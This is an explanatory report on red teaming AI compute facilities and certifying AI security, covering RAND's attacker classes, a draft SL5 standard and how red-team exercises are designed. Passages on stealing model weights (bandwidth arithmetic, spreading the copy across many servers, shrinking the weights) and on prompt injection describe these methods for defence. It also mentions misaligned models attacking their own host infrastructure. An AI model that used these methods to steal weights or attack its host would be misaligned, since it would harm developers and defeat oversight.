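# Continuous red teaming of AI infrastructure and the certification of AI security and trustworthiness

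## What is tested and what a certificate says

AI infrastructure consists of the buildings, chips, networks, software, staff access and suppliers that companies use to train, store and run AI models. Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs pursue an attacker's goal, such as copying a model out of the data centre that holds it. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. A red team finds weaknesses at the time of its attack. Whether independent bodies could turn repeated attacks into a regular certificate that an AI system is secure and trustworthy depends first on what the testers examine and what the certifier asserts.

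Suppose a developer rents a cluster, meaning thousands of linked computers, from a data-centre operator, trains a language model on it and sells access over the internet. A hospital buys access and uses the model to summarise patients' letters. Nobody at the hospital has seen the data centre or can look inside the model, so they rely on other people for information about its security.

### The parts of AI infrastructure

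*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in draft as Special Publication 800-239 on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September.

The computing zone holds the accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as graphics processing units and Google's tensor processing units. Fast memory beside each chip holds the model weights while the chip works on them. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. During training the chips must keep exchanging partial results, so high-speed links join the accelerators within a rack and another network joins the racks. Most of the traffic therefore stays inside the building. The think tank Foundation for American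 Innovation, in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), argues that this makes two standard defences less useful: splitting a network into segments and inspecting what passes between them.

The storage zone holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model that let engineers resume training after a fault. As the Foundation for American Innovation points out, a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, so a thief doesn't need to wait for training to finish.

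Requests from outside, such as the hospital's, enter through the access zone. There, a service called a gateway routes them to the right machines, counts usage, enforces limits and filters content. The operator's administrators log in through the same zone. The management zone contains the software that schedules jobs, controls identities and monitors for intruders. It also connects to the baseboard management controller, a small processor on each server's motherboard that lets administrators restart or reconfigure the machine independently of its operating system. An intruder who controls that processor operates at a lower level than most of the security software.

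Guo and Tomlinson name suppliers and insiders among the threats, but they leave the protection of the site, building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to separate work. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a report for the think tank New America, covers more of these areas. It describes a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centres, in which hackers reached the company's financial records. It also describes attackers who learn what a processor is doing by measuring its fan power, sound or electromagnetic field. A tester who looked only at the four computing zones could miss both kinds of attack.

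### What an attacker may want

The most discussed target is the model's weights, which an intruder or an employee might steal from storage. A distillation attack can capture much of their value without access to them. The attacker uses an ordinary account to send the model a very large number of queries, then trains a smaller model on the answers. Securing the storage zone does not prevent this, so the defence has to be at the gateway.

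Algorithmic secrets, the methods the developer used to train the model, are a different target. They exist in code and in employees' heads, and a rival who learns them can use them for every later model.

Other attackers want to do damage. They may alter the training data or a checkpoint so that the finished model misbehaves. They may also stop the service by attacking the cooling or by flooding the gateway with requests that take a lot of computation to answer. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. A careful saboteur could probably pass off deliberate damage as ordinary failures for some time.

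Finally, an attacker may target the model's work rather than the model itself. The usual technique is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in text the model will read. In the hospital's case, that text could be a patient's letter.

The three parties in the example fear different things, a situation that Guo and Tomlinson call a "Trust Dilemma". The developer wants its weights safe from the operator and from other tenants of the same cluster. The operator worries about tenants running malicious code. The hospital wants its letters kept private from all of them. A fault can harm one party without affecting the others. For example, if the operator does not clear an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next tenant may be able to read what the last one left there. So even a thorough test that the operator commissions for its own purposes may leave out what the hospital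 cares about.

### Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

A vulnerability scan automatically checks a list of machines for publicly known flaws, such as an outdated version of the gateway's software. The hospital can conclude from a clean scan that somebody keeps those machines patched, but it learns nothing about unpublished flaws or a technician who takes bribes.

A penetration test is an authorised search for exploitable flaws in a listed set of systems, and is narrower than red teaming. NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* describes assessors who try to defeat a system's security features, "typically working under specific constraints". *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's reproduction of a passage from NIST's security catalogue, lists these constraints as time, resources and skills, and distinguishes the work of skilled testers from automated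 scanning. People can combine two minor flaws into one serious breach, which a scanner usually cannot do.

Suppose the developer gives a security firm two weeks and the address of the gateway, and the firm fails to get in. The hospital learns that the gateway held for two weeks against that firm, which is useful, but it learns nothing about the management controllers on the rented servers. Those belong to the operator, and the developer has no authority to let anyone attack them.

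Testers in a red-team exercise work from a goal more than from a list of systems. NIST's glossary entry *red team exercise* defines it as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, made to assess the organisation and its systems together. A team told to copy a model's weights may try the gateway, then phone the help desk posing as an employee, then try to get in through a supplier. Often few of the defenders know about the exercise, so it also tests whether anyone notices the attack.

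If the team gets the weights, the hospital has proof that a route to them exists, but a failed attempt shows only that this team, with this budget and these rules, did not find one. How reassuring that is depends on how closely the team resembles the attackers the hospital might face.

The term "red teaming" comes from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy. Computer security specialists borrowed it for simulated break-ins, and AI developers then extended it to the search for inputs that make a model produce harmful output or ignore its instructions. A tester can search for such inputs from a chat window without testing the data centre itself. *AI Red Teaming*, which Spring and Bawa wrote for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines AI red teaming as safety and security evaluation by a third party, although developers also use the term for work by their own staff. A hospital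 manager who hears that a vendor has "red-teamed" its system should therefore ask who did the testing and what they attacked.

### Model evaluations and audits

A model evaluation measures how a model behaves under a set procedure. For example, testers might give it five thousand letters with known contents and count the errors in its summaries. That count could be very useful to the hospital if the letters resemble its own, but it can't show whether someone copied the model's weights last month. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls judging a whole from one part an "abstraction error". It argues that risk arises from software, hardware and the company's governance together, and that a model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it.

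An audit is an independent examination of an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines audits more broadly to include a company's internal audits, but it requires the requirements to be fixed before the audit begins. Brundage and colleagues divide an audit into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the company's systems and practices against a standard. If a developer claims that only twelve employees can read the weights, auditors can verify the number from access records, but they need a standard to judge whether twelve is too many.

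ISO/IEC sorts assessments by who carries them out. First-party assessments are done by whoever provides the thing being assessed, second-party assessments by someone with a user's interest in it, and third-party assessments by someone with neither role. A consultant who carries out an internal audit for the developer and under its control is still doing first-party work. If the hospital sends its own experts, their assessment is second-party. Even after a third-party audit, the hospital may not see the full report. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to give it to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders may get a summary or a redacted version.

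### Certificates and the bodies behind them

In certification, a certifier reviews test reports or audit findings, decides whether they show that the requirements hold, and issues a statement to that effect. The ISO/IEC vocabulary calls any such statement an attestation. The word has an unrelated meaning in computer hardware, where it refers to a chip's cryptographically signed statement about which software it is running. The European data-infrastructure association Gaia-X reproduces the ISO/IEC text in its glossary entry *Attestation*, with a note that the assurance does not by itself amount to a contractual or legal guarantee. The hospital therefore needs a clause in its contract if it wants compensation after a breach.

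The assurance a certificate gives depends on what was assessed and against which requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), gives the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, and so will not give a buyer confidence in the pot. Similarly, in AI, the operator could hold a genuine certificate for its building and the developer a genuine one for its office network, without either certificate covering the management software through which the operator's staff can reach the developer's weights.

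A certificate can cover a product, the way an organisation runs itself (its management system), or the skills of an individual, such as a tester. For a management-system certificate, auditors compare the organisation's documented policies with a standard and check that staff follow them. The hospital can reasonably infer from such a certificate that the developer handles security in an orderly way, with people responsible for it and a procedure for incidents, but not that the gateway would withstand a competent attack.

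The weak point in certifying AI data centres is the requirements. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that there are no established security standards specific to these facilities yet, and the Foundation for American Innovation finds that the most widely used security standards were not written with AI training in mind. A certifier can honestly certify that a cluster meets rules for ordinary computing, but the certificate will have little to do with checkpoints or accelerator networks.

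Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent to do its work. Certifiers in most countries can operate without it, according to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), though many seek it to show their competence. IAF was one of two international accreditation organisations until Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over the work of both on 1 January 2026. If the developer's certifier is accredited for the relevant standard, the hospital has better reason to believe the certificate, but it learns nothing more about the developer.

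### Security and trustworthiness

Spring and Bawa cite NIST's definition of security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to harm or damage a system. Trustworthiness includes security, but also reliability (the model does its job consistently), fairness (it does not treat groups of people unjustly), transparency (people can find out how it works and where it fails) and human oversight (someone can check and overrule it). A system can therefore be secure without being trustworthy, as the hospital's model would be if it ran in a data centre that no attacker could breach but misread one letter in ten.

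Pass-or-fail testing needs a requirement that different testers can check and agree on. Carnahan and Phelps ask for standards that are precise and open to objective verification. Their example is a standard for water pipes, which sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and the method for testing a sample. Parts of security come close to this. For example, testers can agree on whether a red team copied a model's weights.

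Before a certifier can test a model for fairness, somebody has to choose how to measure it, and that choice is moral and political. Suppose the hospital also uses the model to flag urgent letters for two groups of 1,000 patients each. In group A 500 letters are urgent, and in group B 100. In both groups the model catches 80 per cent of the urgent letters and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest, so by that measure it treats the groups alike. But group A gets 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, while group B gets 80 correct and 90 false. About 89 per cent of the flags are right in group A and only about 47 per cent in group B, so by this second measure the model treats the groups very differently. As long as the rates of urgency differ and the model raises any false alarms, no adjustment can make both measures equal across the groups.

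Transparency and oversight raise a different problem, because auditors often cannot easily check the parts that matter. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person give final approval before a model goes into service. An auditor can confirm from the records that someone approved every release, but it is much harder to establish whether that person understood the release or felt free to refuse it.

Spring and Bawa would resist drawing too sharp a line between AI and other software. They argue that engineers have long tested software for safety and reliability, including programs whose behaviour is hard to predict. Their examples are the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s, and automated brakes, which must work on slick roads and with pedestrians in unexpected places. This is a fair point about reliability, but brakes perform a single task,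 and engineers can state the conditions and the safety margin. An AI developer sells the same model to hospitals, law firms and schools, so a figure for its reliability means little unless the task is specified. The comparison also doesn't help with testing fairness, because people disagree about what fairness requires.

Trustworthiness can still be certified. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows for general requirements, which an inspector assesses by professional judgement. However, two competent inspectors may reach different verdicts on the same system, and a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell how close the call was. Security has a milder form of this problem. A requirement to "resist attack" is incomplete until it specifies the attacker, because a lone amateur and a foreign intelligence service would call for very different tests.

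## Attackers and security levels

Anyone who claims that the operator's data centre is secure has to say which attackers it is secure against. Good locks, prompt software updates and staff who recognise fraudulent emails may protect it from nearly every criminal who scans the internet for easy targets, but they would barely slow an intelligence agency that had bribed a technician.

The usual scale for doing so comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with 32 people, including national-security officials and security staff at AI companies. It sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a corresponding security level, SL1 to SL5, as the defence that should stop each class.

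### Five classes of attacker

RAND describes each class of operation by comparing it to a team with a given size, working time and maximum budget.

| Class | Who might mount it | People | Time | Budget | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
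| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals (an insider has fewer resources but more access) | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

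Attackers in the higher classes also start with more infrastructure and support. An OC1 attacker has no tools in place, while an OC3 team has major infrastructure for cyberattacks. OC4 and OC5 attackers can call on a state to give them legal cover or intercept communications. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

The classes describe operations, and one organisation can mount operations of several classes. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but that only a handful of operations are run at OC5. The class of attack a data centre faces from a state therefore depends on how badly that state wants its contents. The same building may hold the hospital's letters, which might interest a gang of blackmailers, and the weights of a leading model, which could become some government's top priority.

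The dollar figures are a rough guide, especially for states. A government that has built tools and networks for earlier operations can reuse them at little cost, so RAND warns against judging a system's security by what it would cost to break in from scratch.

### Five levels of defence

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" the matching class of attack, though at SL2 and SL4 this covers only "most" such operations. The SL5 definition is weaker still, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". A company could meet that definition with a good argument that later turned out to be wrong.

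The word "most" in the definition of SL4 matters when attackers can try again. If a facility has a 95 per cent chance of stopping any one OC4 operation, and ten such operations target it independently, the chance that it stops all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. A facility could therefore meet the definition and still have its weights stolen within a few years if enough agencies tried.

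To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. It then asked experts to score how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). As a rule, a defence belongs in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attacks score 1 for every class up to OC3 but above 1 for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

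Each security level adds to the requirements of the one below. SL1 requires ordinary good practice, such as regular updates and a second proof of identity at login. At SL2, the company keeps weights only on servers and logs sensitive access. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an intruder must get through two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and moves critical protections from software into hardware. SL5 requires eight layers and a completely isolated network. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Outside testing begins at SL2, and red teams have to imitate stronger attackers as the levels rise.

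Each level therefore combines an outcome (this attacker probably fails) with a list of measures that experts expect to produce it. A certifier can check each measure but would have to infer the outcome. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. Above SL3 they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A certifier could probably defend an SL2 certificate today, but issuing an SL5 certificate would mean taking a side in a dispute that specialists have not settled.

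### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) proposes requirements for the top level. Version 0.1, published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier, drew on advice from security staff at AI companies, data-centre operators and former officials. The requirements are meant to protect against the attacker in the table's bottom row, a force comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the help of a state. The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Because buildings, chips and vetting programmes take years to prepare, the draft covers those first and leaves many other controls for later versions.

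The SL5 network is mainly meant for a developer that is close to fully automating its own AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept cutting the model off from the internet. The hospital could not use a model kept this way, because the SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts. RAND had run into the same difficulty and thought that serving models to customers at SL5 would need further research.

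The network is air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. It may link several sites if the traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. The network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated areas that hold the protected models and the machines that run them. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. Nobody may write and run code interactively in an enclave, and every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters. Research experiments, including those that AI models write and run, take place outside the enclaves in confined environments.

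A physical device caps the rate at which data can leave each enclave, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. This cap could rule out training one model across distant sites, since the machines would normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. The paper lists this as an open problem.

The buildings follow an adapted version of the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. They have shielding against stray radio signals, double-door entrances that let staff in one at a time, and no wireless devices. Inside the enclaves, the accelerators must protect the weights even from their own host server. Each chip must decrypt data only internally, block the server's access to its memory, and run only signed code. Current products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory isolation depends on the server's main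 processor, and the commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Designers must build in these features before manufacture, so a developer that wants them in 2028 has to persuade chipmakers well beforehand.

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. For suppliers, the draft calls for inventories, inspection of components and, where the market allows, more than one source. It also treats outside data as a supply that someone may have tampered with. The developer must keep training text in a separate staging area until it has screened the text for content designed to corrupt a model.

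Most of the SL5 draft is an overlay on NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53. It reprints each control it uses and adds what SL5 requires beyond it. Organisations that already use the catalogue can immediately see the difference, and auditors can build on work they know. But the overlay leaves some values blank. For example, one control requires organisations to test whether data can leak out, but lets each organisation choose how often.

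Other gaps are harder to fill. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough to keep out a state's agents, or whether governments will have to help. They regard reliable detection of corrupted data as an unsolved research problem, and they aren't sure that long-distance links can be made safe from a state. The draft also has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the site. This first-party assessment is an odd basis for trust in a facility meant to withstand the strongest attackers in the world, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether it gives real assurance compared with government accreditation.

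### How long it takes to copy a model

The draft gives no figure for the cap on outbound data either, saying only that it should suit the size of the model and the threat. The time needed to copy a file out under a given cap is the file's size in bits divided by the number of bits that can leave each second. RAND put leading models in the terabyte range in 2024, so a one-terabyte file, which is 8 trillion bits, is a modest example.

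| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

These times assume that the thief can use the line's full capacity. A five-terabyte file takes five times as long. The thief could shorten the transfer by first rounding each number in the model from 16 bits to 4. This usually makes the model somewhat worse, but it cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the time from 93 days to about 23.

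The limit also has to apply to total outgoing traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a thief who controls 10,000 servers and sends a small piece of the model out through each. If each server were allowed 1 megabit per second, the combined rate would be 10 gigabits per second and the theft would take 13 minutes.

Whether a company can work under a low limit depends on what it uses the model for. A limit of one megabit per second still allows about 125,000 characters of plain text, or some 20,000 words, every second. That might be enough for a research group that takes out only results and summaries. But it comes to only about 11 gigabytes a day, so a public service that sends its customers hundreds of gigabytes a day could not operate under it. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely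 useful and thought they would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

For busy services, Rinberg and colleagues also propose checking the traffic. A separate computer reruns the model's answers to check whether the model would have produced them, which leaves a thief little room to hide data in the text. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this reduced the hidden capacity to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. Stealing a one-terabyte model with about a terabyte of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

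Defenders may notice a slow leak before the thief has the whole model, and the model may be out of date by then. But if nobody is looking for the leak, 93 days is only a delay, and a state might well wait that long for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

The bandwidth cap does not stop someone from walking out with a disk. It also gives little protection against distillation, in which a rival could train its own model on the model's answers, because a billion words of answers would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second line in about 13 hours. The cap is nearly useless for keeping research methods secret, since a 20-kilobyte note explaining a new training technique would leave in less than a fifth of a second.

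RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since defined five insight security levels for such knowledge, using the same five classes of attacker. The experts consulted worried most about people, including employees who reveal insights in casual conversation or at conferences. They rated some routes, such as social engineering and leaks through former employees, as feasible even for OC1. A company may reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights but only the second insight level for its methods, so a single level for the whole company would be misleading.

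### What developers say about their own level

The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to RAND's scale in their safety policies, mostly to describe what they or others should do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, recommends that the industry as a whole adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which it calls ASL-3. For automated research, it plans security projects and closer monitoring but does not promise a RAND level.

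Earlier versions went further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations, arguing that it would fall behind less careful rivals if it slowed down alone. The company may be right about competition, but the change leaves customers without a stated minimum on RAND's scale.

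Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals last updated on 19 October 2026, that it hopes to remain highly protected against most attempts to steal its model weights but cannot guarantee a particular level of protection against future attackers. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, largely to learn how much the security measures would reduce productivity. The prototype did not have equally strong physical protection. Anthropic planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, and it aims to harden its systems broadly by 1 July 2027.

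The SL5 draft has a target of 2028 or 2029 and is meant for a company close to having AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could do this as soon as early 2027. If it does, the models most worth stealing could exist a year or more before the defences designed for them.

Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its "critical capability levels", the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of severe harm. It published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026. According to a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version sets a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. RAND puts such attackers in OC3, so the new level includes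 some SL3 protection, but DeepMind does not claim that it meets all of SL3. A buyer would need to know which SL3 measures are missing.

None of these statements is an independent finding that a company has reached a given RAND level. Anthropic grades its own progress on the roadmap, but it seeks outside review of its Risk Reports, in which it argues that the risks of its models are acceptable. In April 2026 it announced that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight of the company, could request such reviews and approve the reviewers. These reviews are a useful check on the company's reasoning, but a reviewer can find a report persuasive without trying to break into the data centre. How much more an audit could establish depends on the auditors' access.

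### Where the scale is hard to apply

RAND's OC3 category includes both a disgruntled engineer and a criminal syndicate with ten professionals and $1 million. RAND groups the two because defending against each costs about the same, but the defences only partly overlap, and SL3 requires both sets. A data centre that would defeat the syndicate but lets one engineer copy the weights has therefore not reached SL3, however well it does in external tests. SL2 gives no assurance against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

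The classification works less well if the engineer is helping a foreign government. The operation then combines an insider's access with a state's resources, which makes it OC4 or OC5, even though the engineer looks no different to the company. Background checks are the obvious defence, but Thiergart and colleagues fear that a private company cannot do them well enough. Reducing the number of people with access would also help. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut it to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

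An attacker who gets in through a compromised supplier need not be a state. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs could exploit the open-source software on which most AI development depends, but that tampering with hardware was much harder for OC1 and OC2. Under RAND's SL3, suppliers should be as secure as the company they supply, including the makers of its air conditioning. That is sensible, but an assessor who took it literally would have to assess the suppliers, and then their suppliers.

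A bad component can also leave a system with fewer independent layers than it appears to have. RAND wants eight independent layers at SL5, but if several rely on the same manufacturer's chip, one hidden flaw may open them all. The two encryption devices in the SL5 draft come from different suppliers for this reason. Buyers have far fewer alternatives for accelerators, and the draft accepts that diversity may not always be possible.

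A capable AI model working inside the network fits none of the five classes. RAND measures attackers in people, months and dollars, and it assumes that an insider has much less expertise than a professional team. A model could have an insider's access and, by running as many copies, do the work of a large team. Background checks and employment contracts have no obvious equivalent for a model. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as insider threats. They expect many of the defences against states to work against these models too, which seems right for the cap on outbound data and the ban on unsigned code. However, version 0.1 contains no measures specific to them.

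*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that experts ranked the study of AI systems attacking their own host infrastructure fifth among the field's most cost-effective priorities, and specifications for top-tier red teaming second. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such testing, as the paper discloses. The case for studying attacks by AI systems on their hosts is still strong, because assessors have no agreed description of the attacker to use when giving a facility a security level against its own models.

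Finally, a facility may guard its weights well and still be easy to sabotage. RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, so a modest attack on the cooling system could stop a training run at a data centre that meets every SL4 measure. Some protections against theft also make interruptions worse. At SL5, for example, RAND expects staff to leave a critical fault unresolved for longer rather than connect an outside device to the isolated network. The SL5 draft includes sabotage among its threats, but the choice of building rules depends on whether the company is mainly worried about theft or also about sabotage, so two sites could both claim SL5 with different protection against sabotage. The hospital needs the service to stay up and the summaries to be correct, and a rating against theft of the weights would not address either need. The hospital would need a separate level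 for sabotage that also names the attacker.

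## Red teaming a compute facility

A security level is a prediction about which attackers would fail, and the most direct way to check it is to have people attack the facility. The developer in the hospital example might want to know whether an OC3 operation (RAND's class for criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders) could copy its weights out of the rented cluster. It hires six testers for twelve weeks. How much it learns depends heavily on what everyone agrees on before the attack begins.

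### Goal, authority and the people who know

The testers try to get a dummy file out of the data centre. Engineers fill the file with random numbers and add a marker so that anyone who finds a copy can recognise it. They store it beside the real model weights, with the same encryption and access rules, because a test on a less guarded server would only show how well that server is guarded.

The file should also be as large as the real one, because a cap on outbound data that would delay the theft of the weights for months would let a small file through quickly. But the team may not have time to copy a full-size file. At 1 megabit per second, one terabyte takes 93 days to copy, which is longer than the whole exercise. The developer could instead let the team copy for three days and calculate how long the rest would take, but going unnoticed for three days would be rather weak evidence that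 a thief could go unnoticed for another 90.

A red team exercise needs a separate goal for sabotage. Testers can prove that they control the cooling system by changing a harmless label in its software, without switching the system off.

Next, the testers need written authority that names them, the systems, the dates and the permitted methods. Without it, they may be committing a crime. The developer can sign for its own accounts, software and staff, but the operator has to sign for its building, guards and management controllers. Neither can consent on behalf of another tenant or a software supplier. Anything that nobody will sign for is excluded from the exercise, but a real attacker could still use it, so the final report should list these exclusions.

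Only a small control group knows about the exercise, perhaps a senior executive, the head of security, a lawyer and one manager at the operator. Everyone else works as usual, including the analysts who watch for intruders. The head of security has a conflict of interest, since the exercise also tests the security department, but may be the only person who knows which systems are too fragile to attack.

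The control group must also be able to tell the exercise from a real attack. The testers log each action and its time, and when an analyst reports a suspicious login, the group looks for it in the log. If it isn't there, someone else may be in the network, and the testers stop while the defenders deal with the intruder.

### Starting inside the network

Testers who start from the public internet may spend eleven weeks of a twelve-week test getting past the gateway, which leaves one week to test everything behind it. If they never get past it, the developer can't tell whether its inner defences would have stopped an attacker.

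The problem gets worse as a facility adds layers. RAND's SL4 calls for four independent layers of security. If each layer stops this team 70 per cent of the time, the team gets through all four in about 0.8 per cent of exercises (0.3⁴). It would reach the fourth layer in fewer than three exercises out of a hundred, so the developer could run tests for decades and learn almost nothing about that layer. If the team starts behind the third layer instead, it can attack the fourth on its first day.

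The calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently. If all four rely on the same flawed chip, testers who attack them one at a time may report four separate weaknesses and miss the common cause. At least one team should therefore try to get through all four layers in a single attack.

Giving testers access at the start also makes up for a shortage of labour. Six people working for twelve weeks is about 1.4 person-years, while RAND describes an OC4 operation as comparable to 100 people working for a year. Hardly any developer will pay for 100 person-years of attack. But a developer can give its testers what the larger team would probably have obtained, such as an employee's login and drawings of the network. For OC5, the strongest attackers, Gekker and colleagues would have the testers start with an insider's credentials, physical entry to the building, full knowledge of the systems,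 and the network access that an attacker could gain by exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

Defenders sometimes object that this is unfair because no outsider would have got so far. The objection fails for OC3, a class that includes insiders, who already have access. It has more force when the testers receive a set of advantages that no single attacker is likely to have together. In either case, the result is conditional on what the testers were given. "Given an engineer's account, the team copied the file in eleven days" is a useful finding, but the hospital would badly misread it if the summary didn't mention the account.

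### Tactics and stop rules

The written authorization lists the technical, social and physical tactics the testers may use. A company that allows only technical tactics leaves its help desk and loading bay untested. Gekker and colleagues want specifications to describe the aggressive tactics plainly, including malicious code, deception of staff, attempts to get into the building, and "real or simulated human intelligence", meaning information an attacker gets from people.

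Simulating a bribed employee is usually more sensible than offering real bribes. An engineer who knows about the exercise can play the employee and hand over whatever such an accomplice could reach. Offering staff real bribes would be an important test, but it would treat them badly, and most companies would rightly refuse. Even milder deception requires care. If a help-desk worker lets a tester in, the report should describe the procedure that failed and omit the worker's name, because staff who expect punishment will hide their next mistake.

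Testers also need AI-specific knowledge. Gekker and colleagues expect ordinary red teams to overlook the systems that serve models to customers, the training pipeline, and the access controls on training data and checkpoints. They also want teams to assess whether an intruder could work faster by taking over a company's internal AI tools. They therefore recommend teams that include both conventional security experts and people who know how developers build and run models.

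Stop rules protect people who did not agree to the exercise. If the testers find the hospital's letters, they leave them unopened and record that they could have opened them. They also stop if they are about to interrupt a training run or affect a fire alarm. The control group can stop them at any time, so it needs a telephone number that somebody answers day and night.

### From the first alarm to the retest

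The testers might start with an engineer's account and reach the storage system on day 6. On day 8 they set off an alert, which an analyst closes as a false alarm. They begin copying the dummy file out of the facility on day 11. On day 13 another analyst notices the traffic and cuts them off before most of the file has left.

The developer protected the file but responded slowly. The alarm worked on day 8, but nobody acted on it for five days, and a thief with a faster connection would have finished by then. The developer would want to know why the first analyst dismissed the alert, how many other alerts arrived during the same shift, and whether anyone reviews dismissed alerts.

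With ten weeks left, ending the exercise would waste most of what the developer has paid for. The control group can instead quietly give the testers a new account and let them look for a different route. It then has to record the help, so that readers of the report don't think the second attempt was unaided.

The report combines the testers' log with the defenders' records. It should also cover failed attempts and weaknesses the testers noticed but could not exploit in the time they had. Gekker and colleagues want specifications to cover how companies should treat these unexploited weaknesses. A company would be unwise to ignore them, since an attacker with a bigger budget might succeed. An attacker could use the full report as a guide to stealing the weights, so the developer will circulate few copies.

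Every finding then gets a deadline based on its severity. Gekker and colleagues give the example of two weeks for urgent vulnerabilities and four weeks for high-priority ones. These periods seem reasonable for a faulty procedure or an account with too many rights, but they are far too short for fixing a flaw in an accelerator or a badly placed door. In those cases the developer would need a temporary measure, such as moving the weights to other machines, until it can make a permanent repair. A specification can't enforce its own deadlines, so enforcement depends on the company's policies or on a regulator, as Gekker and colleagues acknowledge.

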